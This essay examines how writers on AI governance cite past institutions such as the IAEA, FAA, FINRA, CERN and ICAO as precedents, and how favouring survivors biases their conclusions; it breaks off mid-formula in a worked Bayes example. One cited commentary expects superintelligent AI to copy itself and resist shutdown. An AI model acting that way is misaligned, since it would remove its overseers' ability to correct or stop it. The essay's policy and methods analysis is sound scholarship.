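# Success Stories and Failed Institutions as Historical Precedents for AI Governance

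## What it means to argue from a precedent

In debates about governing artificial intelligence (AI), a precedent is a past institution, treaty or reform that someone cites as a reason to expect, or to design, something similar for AI. Nuclear inspection and aviation safety are familiar examples. People usually choose success stories, meaning cases they believe achieved their purpose. Critics answer that other institutions failed and other proposals were never carried out, and that leaving these out makes governing a dangerous technology look easier than it has been. How much the omission matters depends on what the writer is using the precedent to prove.

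### One proposal, step by step

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, discussed how to govern future AI systems far more capable than even a machine with general human abilities. They expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for these systems, referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deploys a system. It would focus on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final, and leave individual countries to decide matters such as what an AI may say. Companies could start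 by voluntarily adopting parts of the scheme, and individual countries could follow before any agency existed.

Written out in full, the reasoning runs like this:

1. A past technology posed a grave danger.
2. Governments responded by creating an institution.
3. The institution produced a good result.
4. AI resembles the past technology in the respects that matter, so a similar institution should do similar good.

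The founders stated only part of this argument. They named the IAEA, and they gave nuclear energy as a common example of a technology so dangerous that society cannot simply react to harm after it happens. They did not claim that the IAEA has worked. The reader supplies that step, probably without noticing.

Any link in the argument can fail, including the one from danger to institution. Describing the IAEA purely as a response to danger, for example, leaves out half of its origin. The agency traces its creation in 1957 to the "deep fears and expectations" that nuclear technology aroused, and to a speech that President Eisenhower gave to the United Nations (UN) General Assembly in December 1953. It still promotes peaceful nuclear technology alongside its inspection work, and the prospect of help with that technology gave many governments a reason to join.

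Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), a commentary from a London think tank, rates the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. In North Korea, it says, the agency found a breach but could not help to reverse it. The inspections have a fairly narrow task, which the IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes as verifying that states keep their legal promise not to misuse nuclear facilities or divert material from peaceful uses. The absence of nuclear war is a much larger result, and the agency deserves only part of the credit for it. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary, the former British defence secretary Des Browne attributes the world's escape to "statecraft, luck, and occasionally the narrowest of margins". If luck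 contributed, copying the institution cannot be relied on to reproduce the outcome.

An argument from precedent also depends on how closely the earlier case resembles AI, so people who agree about the history of the IAEA can still disagree about whether it is relevant to AI. Chatham House accepts that the IAEA succeeded but rejects it as a model, partly because nuclear weapons posed a known and quantifiable existential risk from early in their development, as Hiroshima and Nagasaki demonstrated. Browne points to a different problem with the comparison. Nuclear weapons are instruments that cannot improve themselves, copy themselves or resist shutdown, whereas he expects superintelligent systems to be capable of all three.

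### The practice in 2026

Arguments of this form have become more common among the heads of the leading AI companies. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a regulator modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that the best analogy for present AI is to cars, airplanes and drugs, which modern economies need but which kill many people when badly designed or operated. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to undergo outside testing for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that speeds up the other dangers. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei warned that the most powerful systems may soon look less like airplanes and more like weapons-grade nuclear material, and that the rules would then have to be tougher.

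Within five weeks, two of Amodei's rivals had published their own plans, each based on a different precedent. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summed up the three plans as an FAA for AI (from Amodei), an IAEA for AI (from Altman) and a FINRA for AI (from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind). The US securities industry pays for FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, and the federal government oversees it.

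Altman's case shows that the same label can cover different institutions, since the IAEA's name has been used both for an inspectorate over every large project and for something closer to a club with conditions of entry. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported that he repeated the phrase "something like an IAEA" at a summit in India earlier in the year, where he stressed the ability to respond rapidly to changing circumstances. By July, the plan that Axios filed under the same name was a US-led forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards, using access to advanced models and to markets as leverage. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) points out that Altman's July article never mentions the UN, although the IAEA began with a speech to the UN.

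The other bodies that writers often name differ from one another at least as much:

- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which governments founded through a convention in 1944, helps states to agree on technical standards for flying. Interpreting and applying the standards, as ICAO explains, remains the business of each state.
- The FAA has powers of command inside one country. The FAA's *What we do* lists the main ones: it issues and enforces minimum standards for building, operating and maintaining aircraft, certifies aircrew and the airports that airlines use, and runs air traffic control.
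- CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, pools its member states' money to build machines that few of them could afford alone. It regulates nobody.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives policymakers regular assessments of the state of climate science. The IPCC conducts no research of its own and has no power over emissions.

Surveys of the field have counted how often each of these appears. The logic of the argument depends less on that count than on the claim the writer uses the case to support.

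### Three claims that a precedent can support

A precedent can support the claim that such an institution is possible, that a certain design works, or that a crisis is likely to produce an institution. Writers shift between these claims, often within a paragraph, though each needs quite different evidence.

The possibility claim is the most modest. In the magazine essay *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the international chemical weapons watchdog, write that "we have governed global risks before". *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), similarly argues that history "offers plenty of precedent", in reply to sceptics who think that today's geopolitics rules out new agreements.

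One case is enough to show that something can happen, however many similar attempts have failed, so someone who argues only for possibility can leave out the failures. But the case has to match what is being proposed. The inspections that Chatham House describes take place in civil facilities, such as power plants and research reactors, and are meant to keep states without nuclear weapons from moving material into military programmes. OpenAI's founders wanted inspectors in every project above the threshold, including the leaders' own. The nuclear equivalent would be something like inspecting the great powers' weapons laboratories, and the IAEA's work in civil reactors does not show that those powers would allow it. A better precedent for inspection between rivals would be the missile inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range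 forces.

The design claim, that some feature of an institution caused its success and would do the same for AI, needs more evidence. The feature might be compulsory testing before release or funding by the industry. Checking the claim requires looking at institutions that failed as well as those that succeeded. Suppose every successful regulator on a list takes money from the industry it oversees. That is no reason to recommend industry funding if the regulators that failed took industry money too, because the feature then doesn't distinguish the two groups.

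A claim about design usually needs evidence from failures, but sometimes an observer can see the mechanism work within a single case. If an inspector finds a crack in a wing and the airline grounds the aircraft, an observer can tell that the inspection caught the fault without comparing the agency to others. It is harder to tell whether a whole system of inspection makes flying safer than another system would, and that requires comparison.

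A writer may also name an existing agency without claiming that its design worked. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* names FINRA once, as a model for a standards body that would test advanced AI systems. It defends the plan by reasoning about AI: money from industry would attract technical talent and pay for large-scale testing, and a technical body could update its tests every few months. It offers no evidence that FINRA has served investors well. Amodei likewise doesn't appeal to the FAA's safety record. Both essays use the older agency mainly to illustrate the kind of body the author has in mind, which doesn't require evidence from failed institutions. Readers go wrong when they take the illustration as evidence and credit the new body with the old one's reputation.

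The crisis claim is that a disaster, or a bad scare, will probably bring about the institution that calmer times would not. It rests on the crisis-reform thesis, the general belief that crises tend to bring about policy reform. Chesterman and Hall, two academics who took part in the UN's advisory body on AI, touch on it when they urge governments to found an International AI Agency "before a crisis forces our hand". They think that waiting for a crisis would already be a failure, but their phrase still implies that one would force someone to act. Amodei makes a milder version of the claim. He sees a "window of opportunity" in 2026 because visible risks, early economic disruption and a public backlash have together made policymakers unusually open to action.

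Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event, such as an air crash, that draws political attention to a problem. Amodei's main example, the discovery that the model Claude Mythos Preview posed serious risks to cybersecurity, is a borderline case because people were alarmed mostly by harm that might follow.

A list of successes, however long, cannot support the crisis claim, which is that an institution will follow a crisis. If ten respected institutions were each founded after a disaster, the list shows only that a crisis came before each institution. In probability notation, it gives P(crisis | institution), but the claim is about P(institution | crisis). If those ten institutions came out of twelve crises, the chance that a crisis led to an institution is 10/12, or about 83 percent. If they came out of two hundred, it is 10/200, or 5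 percent. Calculating that chance requires counting the crises that led to no institution as well.

The list lacks a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a whole class of cases, before anyone knows anything about the particular case. Choosing this class, called the reference class, takes judgement because a future AI disaster would belong to several at once (industrial accidents, security scares, international crises), and these may have different rates. Claims about frequency can be easy to miss in ordinary prose. Chesterman and Hall conclude from past technological revolutions that building guardrails before a disaster is "almost always" cheaper than repairing the damage afterwards. They may well be right, but "almost always" describes a rate, and they name no cases from which a reader could work it out.

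### What can become of an institution

Missing cases can mislead because they are seldom missing at random. Someone whose grandmother still has a working refrigerator from the 1970s may conclude that manufacturers built them better then, but the ones that broke down were scrapped long ago. This error is called survivorship bias, and it arises when cases that disappeared are missing from the evidence. It is easy to make the same mistake about institutions, because a working agency has a headquarters, a press office and a web page about its history, while a treaty that failed in negotiation leaves a box of papers in an archive.

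We need terms for the missing cases before we can add them back. A success is an institution that achieved its purpose. This test is simple only when the institution has a single purpose. The FAA's listed roles include promoting safety and encouraging civil aviation, and an agency could do well at one and badly at the other.

A stillborn institution is a body or treaty that governments proposed or even signed but that never came into operation. In 1946, for example, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed that the UN should control the world's nuclear resources and ensure that states used them only for peaceful purposes. CISAC's *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, a commentary from a Stanford University research centre, praises the offer as "unprecedented and noble". The Soviet Union would not accept the terms, and the proposed UN authority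 never came into being. The IAEA followed eleven years later with much weaker powers. An account that begins in 1957 shows an institution meeting the nuclear danger but leaves out the failed plan that came first.

A dormant institution exists legally but does little or none of its work. The UN Charter of 1945 created a Military Staff Committee to direct armed forces for the Security Council. The committee still meets but has never had any such forces to direct. Dormant bodies are easy to mistake for successes because they appear on any list of existing organisations.

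A lasting reform, as a working definition, is a new rule or body that still operates with its main powers ten years later. Ten years is long enough for public attention to fade and for governments to change hands. By this definition, it is too early to judge any AI law or agency of the 2020s, since even a regulator that opened in 2026 could not qualify before 2036. Individual studies of reform often measure something else, such as whether a legislature changed the law at all, so their rates are not necessarily rates of lasting reform.

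## Which precedents AI governance writers choose, and why

If writers on AI governance favour success stories, most of the institutions they name as models should still exist. Three surveys from 2023 and 2024 name enough institutions to check this, but lists of names don't show how writers use each case. The best evidence on that is a 2025 review of research comparing AI with nuclear technology, a field with a famous failed plan.

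### The institutions that writers name

The broadest of the surveys is a review of proposals for new international AI bodies. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, sorted forty-nine proposals into seven models according to what the new body would do. Under each model they listed "common examples", the institutions that other writers often invoke:

- **Building scientific consensus:** the IPCC and IPBES, a similar panel on biodiversity.
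- **Building political consensus and setting norms:** the regular conferences under the UN climate treaty, and clubs of governments such as the G7 and G20.
- **Coordinating policy and regulation:** the World Trade Organization (WTO), ICAO, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering.
- **Enforcing standards or restrictions:** above all the IAEA, along with groups of states that control exports of nuclear and missile technology.
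- **Keeping stability and responding to emergencies:** the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which watches for dangers to the world's financial system.
- **Joint research:** CERN, the fusion energy project ITER, the International Space Station and the Human Genome Project.
- **Distributing benefits or access:** Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria.

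The common examples include two ideas that governments never carried out: the Atomic Development Authority, the central body in the American plan of 1946, and proposals from the early and middle twentieth century to regulate military aviation worldwide.

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) began with the tasks that governing AI might require, grouped them into four possible institutions, and then attached precedents to each. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess opportunities and risks, as the IPCC does for climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, like ICAO, the IAEA and FATF. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, like Gavi, the Global Fund, the IAEA's nuclear fuel reserve or the Atomic Development Authority, which was never created. An AI Safety Project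 would bring researchers and computing power together, like CERN and ITER.

The third survey, Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), contains five case studies by outside experts. Four cover one institution each (ICAO, CERN, the IAEA and the IPCC), and the fifth covers a group of financial bodies: FATF, the FSB, the Bank for International Settlements, and the Basel Committee, which writes rules for bank supervisors. Microsoft said it chose these institutions because people had cited them in debates about AI during 2023 and it wanted to learn more about them, so the selection reflects which precedents were already popular.

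The lists also lean towards one period. In the Microsoft volume, the political scientist Julia Morse points out that ICAO, CERN and the IAEA all date from the two decades after the Second World War, when governments readily signed treaties to create permanent organisations. Since the Cold War ended, governments have preferred informal clubs and task forces. Maas and Villalobos warn that people who base proposals on decades-old organisations often underestimate this change. A treaty body's survival since 1957 is good evidence that such a body can last, but weaker evidence that governments would agree to found one now.

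### Counting them by fate

The combined count from the three lists includes an institution if governments take part in it and either Maas and Villalobos list it as a common example or Ho and colleagues or Microsoft treat it as a model. Organisations, standing forums and joint research programmes qualify, as do plans for them, and each counts once however many writers name it. Declarations, one-off summits, company codes, treaties without a standing body, and departments or facilities inside an agency do not count. A surviving body is "weakened" if, by December 2026, China, Russia or the United States had left it or ordered its own withdrawal, or if one of its main organs had stopped working.

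| Fate by December 2026 | Number | Share | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | 25 | 76% | ICAO, the IAEA, CERN, FATF and 21 others |
| Weakened | 5 | 15% | IPCC, IPBES, UN climate conferences, WTO, Open Skies Consultative Commission |
| Dissolved | 1 | 3% | Human Genome Project |
| Never created | 2 | 6% | Atomic Development Authority, worldwide regulation of military aviation |
| Total | 33 | 100% | |

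The 21 others are the UN agencies for shipping and telecommunications; the UN's environment programme, ozone panel and disaster office; the institutions under the law of the sea convention; Interpol; the OECD; the G7 and G20; three export-control groups; the preparatory commission for the nuclear test ban; the Financial Stability Board, the Bank for International Settlements and the Basel Committee; ITER and the space station; and Gavi and the Global Fund.

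Thirty of the 33 still exist. The one dissolved institution, the Human Genome Project, closed in 2003 because it had finished its work, and the two failures never opened. None of the 33 began work and then collapsed, which is surely one of the outcomes institution designers would most like to understand. The League of Nations, the obvious candidate, appears in Morse's chapter, but as a failure that came before modern global governance rather than as one of the cases to learn from.

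Three of the five weakened bodies were stronger when the surveys appeared. According to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, a White House memorandum of 7 January 2026 set out the US withdrawal from the UN climate convention, the IPCC and dozens of other international bodies. Ara's *Trump withdraws the United States from 66 international organizations* (2026) adds that the list includes IPBES. Sobhan's *Trump withdraws US from 66 international organizations* (2026) reports that the US State Department said the agencies pursued agendas contrary to American interests. The other two had declined earlier. The WTO's appeals body lost its quorum of judges in December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments. The Open Skies commission oversees a treaty that allows unarmed observation flights over members' territory, and the United States left that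 treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021. A list of surviving institutions can therefore go out of date, and some of the models that writers chose in 2023 would be less reassuring precedents today.

Different counting rules would move a few cases, but none of the alternatives below would make failures common. The nuclear test ban treaty has never entered into force, so the full organisation it provides for doesn't exist. The table counts this case as operating because Maas and Villalobos cite the preparatory commission, which runs a working network of monitoring stations. Counting the planned organisation instead would give three bodies never created and 24 operating. Including treaties without a standing body would add some that have ended, such as the 1987 missile treaty, which lapsed in 2019. Counting budget cuts as weakening would shift more bodies out of the top row.

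The table also gives every body equal weight, whether one writer mentioned it or dozens did. Five institutions appear in all three surveys: the IAEA, ICAO, the IPCC, CERN and FATF. All five still exist. The Atomic Development Authority appears in two, which makes it the most prominent failure.

These figures show that writers choose institutions that have survived, which is a narrower criticism than the usual one because an institution can survive without succeeding. The WTO is on the list because it is powerful and centralised, regardless of what has happened to its appeals process. Maas and Villalobos say that they outlined the models without always assessing whether they met their goals, and they name effectiveness as the first direction for further research. They also found that critics of an IAEA for AI mostly attack the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. People can argue at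 length about whether a precedent fits AI without asking how well the institution did its job.

The strength of the tilt is also hard to judge without knowing what an unbiased list would look like. If nearly every institution that governments ever proposed still existed, 30 out of 33 would be unremarkable. Morse reports that treaty-based organisations grew from 66 in 1945 to 313 by the end of the Cold War, but this is net growth, so it doesn't show how many closed, and it omits every body that never opened. No study has measured the bias across the whole literature on AI governance. To do so, someone would have to sample works, code each precedent by its fate and by the claim it supports, and compare the results with a register that included institutions that had closed or never opened.

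### How researchers use nuclear history

The closest thing to a systematic study covers only the nuclear analogy. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, defined broadly enough to include Cold War strategy and arms races as well as reactors and bombs. Hatz searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science, the preprint server arXiv and the open web for English-language articles, preprints, reports and policy briefs. The search combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "nuclear governance", "arms control" and "IAEA", and the web search added phrases like "lessons from" and "historical precedent". Hatz then screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up the reference lists of the selected works.

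Hatz included only works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or only argued for extending existing law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons. These rules suit a review of lessons, but they mean that the 43 works are not a random sample of everything written about AI and nuclear technology. An essay that simply dismissed the comparison, for example, would probably have been excluded. Hatz also did not code each precedent as a success or a failure, so the review gives no percentage to compare with the table. It describes four problem areas instead, and failure is much more visible in some than in others.

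Research on the early development of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at international control, mostly finds disappointing results. Katja Grace studied the physicist Leo Szilard's campaign to keep fission research secret and found that it had limited or ambiguous success at best. Toby Ord traced how Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe examined the postwar plans for international control, none of which governments adopted.

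Research on international security and strategy uses a more mixed set of precedents. Jeffrey Ding compared US successes and failures in sharing nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. He found that complex technologies were harder to share because each side had to trust the other with sensitive information. Other writers in this area adapt initiatives that were actually established. For example, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" takes its name and structure from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. It proposes that participating states regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits, and restrict the supply of essential inputs such as chips to outsiders.

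The IAEA is a frequent model in work on international institutions and agreements. But according to Hatz, most analyses stress its limits, including the difficulty of enforcing its findings and of monitoring software that changes quickly and leaves little physical trace. Many conclude that copying any single institution would be a mistake, and some recommend borrowing functions from several.

Researchers who study domestic safety regulation are the most hopeful. They look to bodies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the FAA for ways of setting risk thresholds, auditing companies and investigating accidents. Hatz describes this group as "quite optimistic" that AI rules can build on proven frameworks. If the nuclear literature is biased towards success, the bias is most likely to appear here, because these researchers want practices that a regulator could adopt soon.

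Hatz also noticed a change over time. Earlier studies often dealt with the 1940s, when scientists and officials were trying to control a technology whose consequences they could only guess at. More recent studies frequently deal with later stages, such as the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the arms control agreements. Hatz suggests that the shift reflects the speed of AI, since a technology already in wide use is better compared with rules that governments put into practice. The shift from failed plans to working institutions is far from complete, as some works from 2024 and 2025 return to the plans of the 1940s.

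### Why surviving institutions dominate

Part of the explanation is practical. An institution that survives has staff, archives and an official history, and it can send someone to a workshop. For its volume, Microsoft invited people who had studied the institutions or participated in them to spend a day at its headquarters. The chapter on CERN is by Christopher Llewellyn Smith, a former head of the laboratory, who knows it well and concludes that it has succeeded in its mission. An organisation that never opened has no former director to invite. This practical difficulty doesn't explain the neglect of every failure, since historians have studied the nuclear plan of 1946 closely. It matters more for obscure cases, where finding out what happened would take months in an archive.

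Designers of AI institutions also need rules they can copy. Llewellyn Smith describes how CERN stopped countries that paid little from outvoting those that paid most. Its finance committee's recommendations need the support of an ordinary majority and of members that together provide 70 percent of the contributions. The statutes of a joint AI laboratory could include the same rule. Ho and colleagues use ICAO in a similar way. States may refuse flights from places that fall short of ICAO's standards, and they might likewise refuse AI imports from countries without certification. Designers can also take a draft rule from a plan that never took effect, but they can't learn from it how members behaved under that rule.

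Institutions that still operate have partial failures too, and these can be just as useful for learning what to avoid. Llewellyn Smith reports that ITER's members contribute mostly equipment rather than cash, so suppliers in different countries have built separate pieces of the same large component. This caused technical problems and raised costs.

However, a designer who borrows only from institutions that survived also inherits an earlier generation's compromises, and may mistake them for the best that anyone could have done. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich observes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the safeguards against the spread of nuclear weapons were the ones states would accept, not the most foolproof ones available.

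Advocates also have reason to prefer institutions that survived, because they have to persuade people that action is worth the trouble. Röhrlich notes that when Altman testified to the US Senate in May 2023, he cited the successful creation of the IAEA. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a way to pause the training of the most advanced AI systems, is another example. It concedes that no existing regime governs computing power as it recommends, calls for "institutional imagination", and then offers four historical arrangements as instructive despite their shortcomings. A proposal that opened with four collapsed treaties might be equally well informed, but it would probably win less support.

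Hopeful writers can also oversimplify a single case. *We've Been Here Before*, by the historians of science and technology David Kaiser and Marc Aidinoff, gives the example of the 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed on precautions for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The paper explains that people routinely praise the meeting as proof that scientists can govern their own risky research, but that public regulation followed. In June 1976, on the same evening that the US government issued guidelines based on the meeting, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing. A board that included doctors, officials and other residents then met in public twice a week through the autumn, while a complete local ban remained possible. The city's ordinance of February 1977 required site inspections and went further than the federal rules,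 and biotechnology flourished there afterwards. The fuller history is still a success story, but it gives public regulation much of the credit that the usual account gives to the scientists' restraint. An AI company that cited Asilomar in favour of self-regulation would therefore be drawing the wrong lesson from it.

Some writers have a stake in which precedents are chosen. The paper by Ho and colleagues has eleven authors, five of whom listed an affiliation with an AI developer: three worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI, and one was an independent contractor for OpenAI. Microsoft sells AI, and its president and the executive responsible for its AI policies wrote the foreword to its volume. Companies in this position could gain from precedents that make governance look orderly and compatible with growth. In a parallel case, Röhrlich argues that Eisenhower's proposal for the IAEA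 was partly an attempt to legitimise nuclear technology despite its risks and to claim leadership over its rules.

But having an interest doesn't prove that a writer's account is slanted. Ho and colleagues end their discussion of each model with doubts about whether it would work, and they warn that negotiations over verification often fail, citing the Biological Weapons Convention. The chapters on ICAO and the IAEA in Microsoft's volume list serious weaknesses as well as achievements. University researchers with no evident tie to a company also use the IAEA as a model, so employment can't be the main explanation for that choice.

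Habit probably matters more. Once a few prominent people have named an institution, everyone else has to discuss it. By June 2023, as Chatham House noted, both Altman and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had suggested an agency like the IAEA. Microsoft then studied the IAEA because people were citing it, and Hatz gives policymakers' use of the nuclear analogy as a reason for scholars to keep examining it. Even a deliberate effort to widen the list can reproduce the pattern. Maas and Villalobos proposed twenty-four examples that writers on AI had neglected, including the World Meteorological Organization and the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. They were looking for promising models, which helps explain why none of the twenty-four is an institution that was proposed but never created.

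### What writers do with failures

Much of this criticism assumes that a precedent serves as a template. Hatz replies that researchers also use nuclear history to find concepts, draw warnings, and widen the range of options, and that these uses do not require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology.

Concepts are easy to borrow from other fields. Cold War strategists developed the idea of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because each could destroy the other in return. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states refrain from seeking dominance through AI because rivals could sabotage their projects. Stafford and colleagues combined ideas about nuclear arms races and patent races. In their model, spending more on safety sometimes increases the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.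 Readers can test such reasoning by asking whether its assumptions hold for AI. The criticism that writers select successes has little force here, because the test is the same whether the idea came from a successful treaty or a failed one.

Writers cite failures to support warnings. Ord concluded from the leaks at the Manhattan Project that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, trusting secrecy to keep their rivals far behind. Other researchers learned from the failed plan of 1946 that a scheme which locks in one country's lead will look unfair to its competitors. Differences between the technologies can also help. If an inspection method worked for uranium because uranium is physical and scarce, writers can learn not to propose it for software. The founders of the UN reasoned from failure too. Morse recounts that Franklin Roosevelt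 concluded from the League of Nations' inability to prevent war that its successor needed American membership and the power to enforce decisions.

The remaining use of precedents is to make people more willing to discuss ambitious ideas. In the 1940s the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control of atomic energy, and the United States formally proposed it in 1946. It was never established, but Hatz argues that because serious people considered it, equally ambitious ideas are easier to discuss today, such as an international monopoly over key resources for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the idea of international control on these grounds.

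Hatz's reply refutes the crude charge that this literature ignores failure. Part of the literature studies failure at length, and two of the three surveys of model institutions include the best-known failed plan. The reply is less effective against the more careful charge that writers choose their cases by outcome. Hatz was mainly answering a different complaint, that AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare. A review can show that researchers use failures as warnings without showing that they do so often, or that proposals for new institutions take the warnings into account.

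The three uses also support different conclusions. A failed plan shows that leaders once considered a radical idea, but it is weak evidence that they would adopt one. A warning drawn from one failure has the same weakness as a recipe drawn from one success, because several things went wrong at once and the case alone cannot show which was decisive. Hatz acknowledges this, citing Zaidi and Dafoe on the difficulty of learning from a single case and from a historical record that may be biased. Adding a famous failure to a list of survivors makes the list less one-sided, but it doesn't provide the comparison needed to support a claim about design.

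## What goes wrong when only successes are studied

A writer who recommends inspection powers because several respected agencies have them is selecting on the outcome, which means choosing cases because they succeeded or failed and then drawing conclusions about what causes success. Statistics courses teach political scientists to avoid this, but many did it anyway when they compared a few countries in depth. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes tested well-known arguments from such comparisons against cases she had not chosen for their outcomes.

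To explain why some countries have grown faster than others, a researcher needs a factor that the fast growers have and the slow growers lack. Geddes argued that studying only the fast growers shows what they have in common but not whether the slow growers lack it.

### Controlled unions and fast growth

Geddes's simplest example concerns economic growth. Scholars who wanted to know why some developing countries had industrialised so quickly usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers during the years of fastest growth, and many scholars concluded that controlling labour helped the economy. This was plausible, since a cheap and compliant workforce might, for instance, attract foreign investors or make exports competitive.

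To check the conclusion, Geddes used human rights reports from the US State Department to score countries from one to four on how far they repressed labour. A one meant unions were free and strikes fairly common. A four meant the government banned or fully controlled unions, strikes hardly ever happened, or violence against workers was very severe. She then compared the scores with World Bank figures for growth in national income per person between 1960 and 1982. Her sample was Taiwan and the developing countries in the World Bank's data, except for communist states, rich oil exporters, very small countries and those in civil war for more than a third of the period.

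Labour repression went with faster growth among seven East Asian countries, but not in the full sample. There, differences in repression accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in growth, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Governments of slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as governments of fast-growing ones. Geddes added that this simple test could not disprove the theory, because a relationship might emerge once researchers controlled for other influences on growth.

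The East Asian result shows that researchers can select only successes without meaning to. Scholars of the region chose their cases by geography, but East Asian countries grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year, compared with 2.2 percent in Latin America and 1.0 percent in Africa, so choosing the region amounted to choosing successes. Choosing cases for convenience can have the same effect. Gisselquist, in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, observes that scholars quite commonly admit to choosing cases for largely practical reasons. If successful agencies keep better archives and answer more letters, a researcher who chooses cases by the material available will end up with a sample of successes.

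### A rule about variation

King, Keohane and Verba (1994) turned the point into a rule in their research methods textbook, *Designing Social Inquiry*. They told researchers to choose cases in a way that allows the outcome to vary, and to avoid designs in which it doesn't vary at all. They thought the rule almost too obvious to mention, yet they found researchers trying to explain the outbreak of war by studying only wars, and voter turnout by interviewing only nonvoters.

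They also described a milder mistake, in which the outcomes studied vary but cover only part of the full range. In their invented example, a business student wants to know whether accounting courses raise starting salaries. Across all graduates, each extra course adds about $10,000. The student looks only at graduates who earn at least $100,000, and finds that each course seems to add about $5,000. High earners who took few courses must have had some other advantage, such as talent or contacts, which makes the courses appear to matter less within this group. Similarly, someone who compares only good agencies with excellent ones risks underrating the features that separate agencies that work from those that don't.

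Selecting on the outcome can make an irrelevant feature look important, but it can also make an important one look weak. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, used the second effect to criticise Geddes. A sample of fast-growing countries should, on average, have weakened the link between repression and growth, but she found a stronger link in East Asia than elsewhere. They suspected that growth worked differently across the countries. They also questioned her follow-up test on the more advanced developing countries, which seemed to leave out Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines. The test also counted Chile and Argentina as repressive countries with slow growth, although in their view powerful labour movements were central to the economic crises there. They expected a substantial positive relationship between repression and growth to return if these problems were corrected.

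The example is therefore less decisive than it first appears, and it doesn't prove that repression has no effect on growth. Geddes's logical point doesn't depend on the example. We can't tell from five fast-growing countries with controlled unions whether slow-growing countries controlled their unions too.

Sampling at random doesn't solve the problem if the failures have already disappeared. King and colleagues borrow an example from the sociologist Charles Tilly. Europe had about five hundred more or less independent political units in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900, so historians who study how states form by comparing England, France and Spain are looking at rare survivors. Similarly, a random sample of the international organisations that exist today would include none that never got started and none that had closed.

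### A hundred invented institutions

Suppose governments founded 100 bodies after crises, 20 of them succeeded, and 16 of those successes have inspection powers. A researcher who studies only the successes finds that 80 percent have inspection powers and recommends them for a new AI agency. Whether this is good advice depends on how many of the 80 failures also have inspection powers, which could be 64 (World A) or only 16 (World B).

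| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes with inspection powers | 16 | 16 |
| Successes without | 4 | 4 |
| Failures with inspection powers | 64 | 16 |
| Failures without | 16 | 64 |
| Share of successes that have the powers | 16/20 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Success rate with the powers | 16/80 = 20% | 16/32 = 50% |
| Success rate without | 4/20 = 20% | 4/68 ≈ 6% |

In World A, bodies with inspection powers succeed no more often than bodies without them. In World B, they succeed about eight times as often. A researcher who studies only successes sees the same 20 cases in both worlds, 16 of them (80 percent) with inspection powers, and so recommends inspection in both. The researcher would recommend it even if all 80 failures had inspection powers. The success rate would then be about 17 percent (16 of 96) for bodies with the powers and 100 percent (4 of 4) for bodies without them.

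Two conditional probabilities are easy to confuse here:

- P(inspection | success) is the share of successful bodies that can inspect. A study of successes can estimate it, and it is 80 percent in both worlds.
- P(success | inspection) is the share of inspecting bodies that succeed. It is 20 percent in World A and 50 percent in World B, and a study of successes cannot estimate it.

Bayes' rule connects them:

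P(success | inspection) = P(inspection | success) × P(success) / P(inspection)

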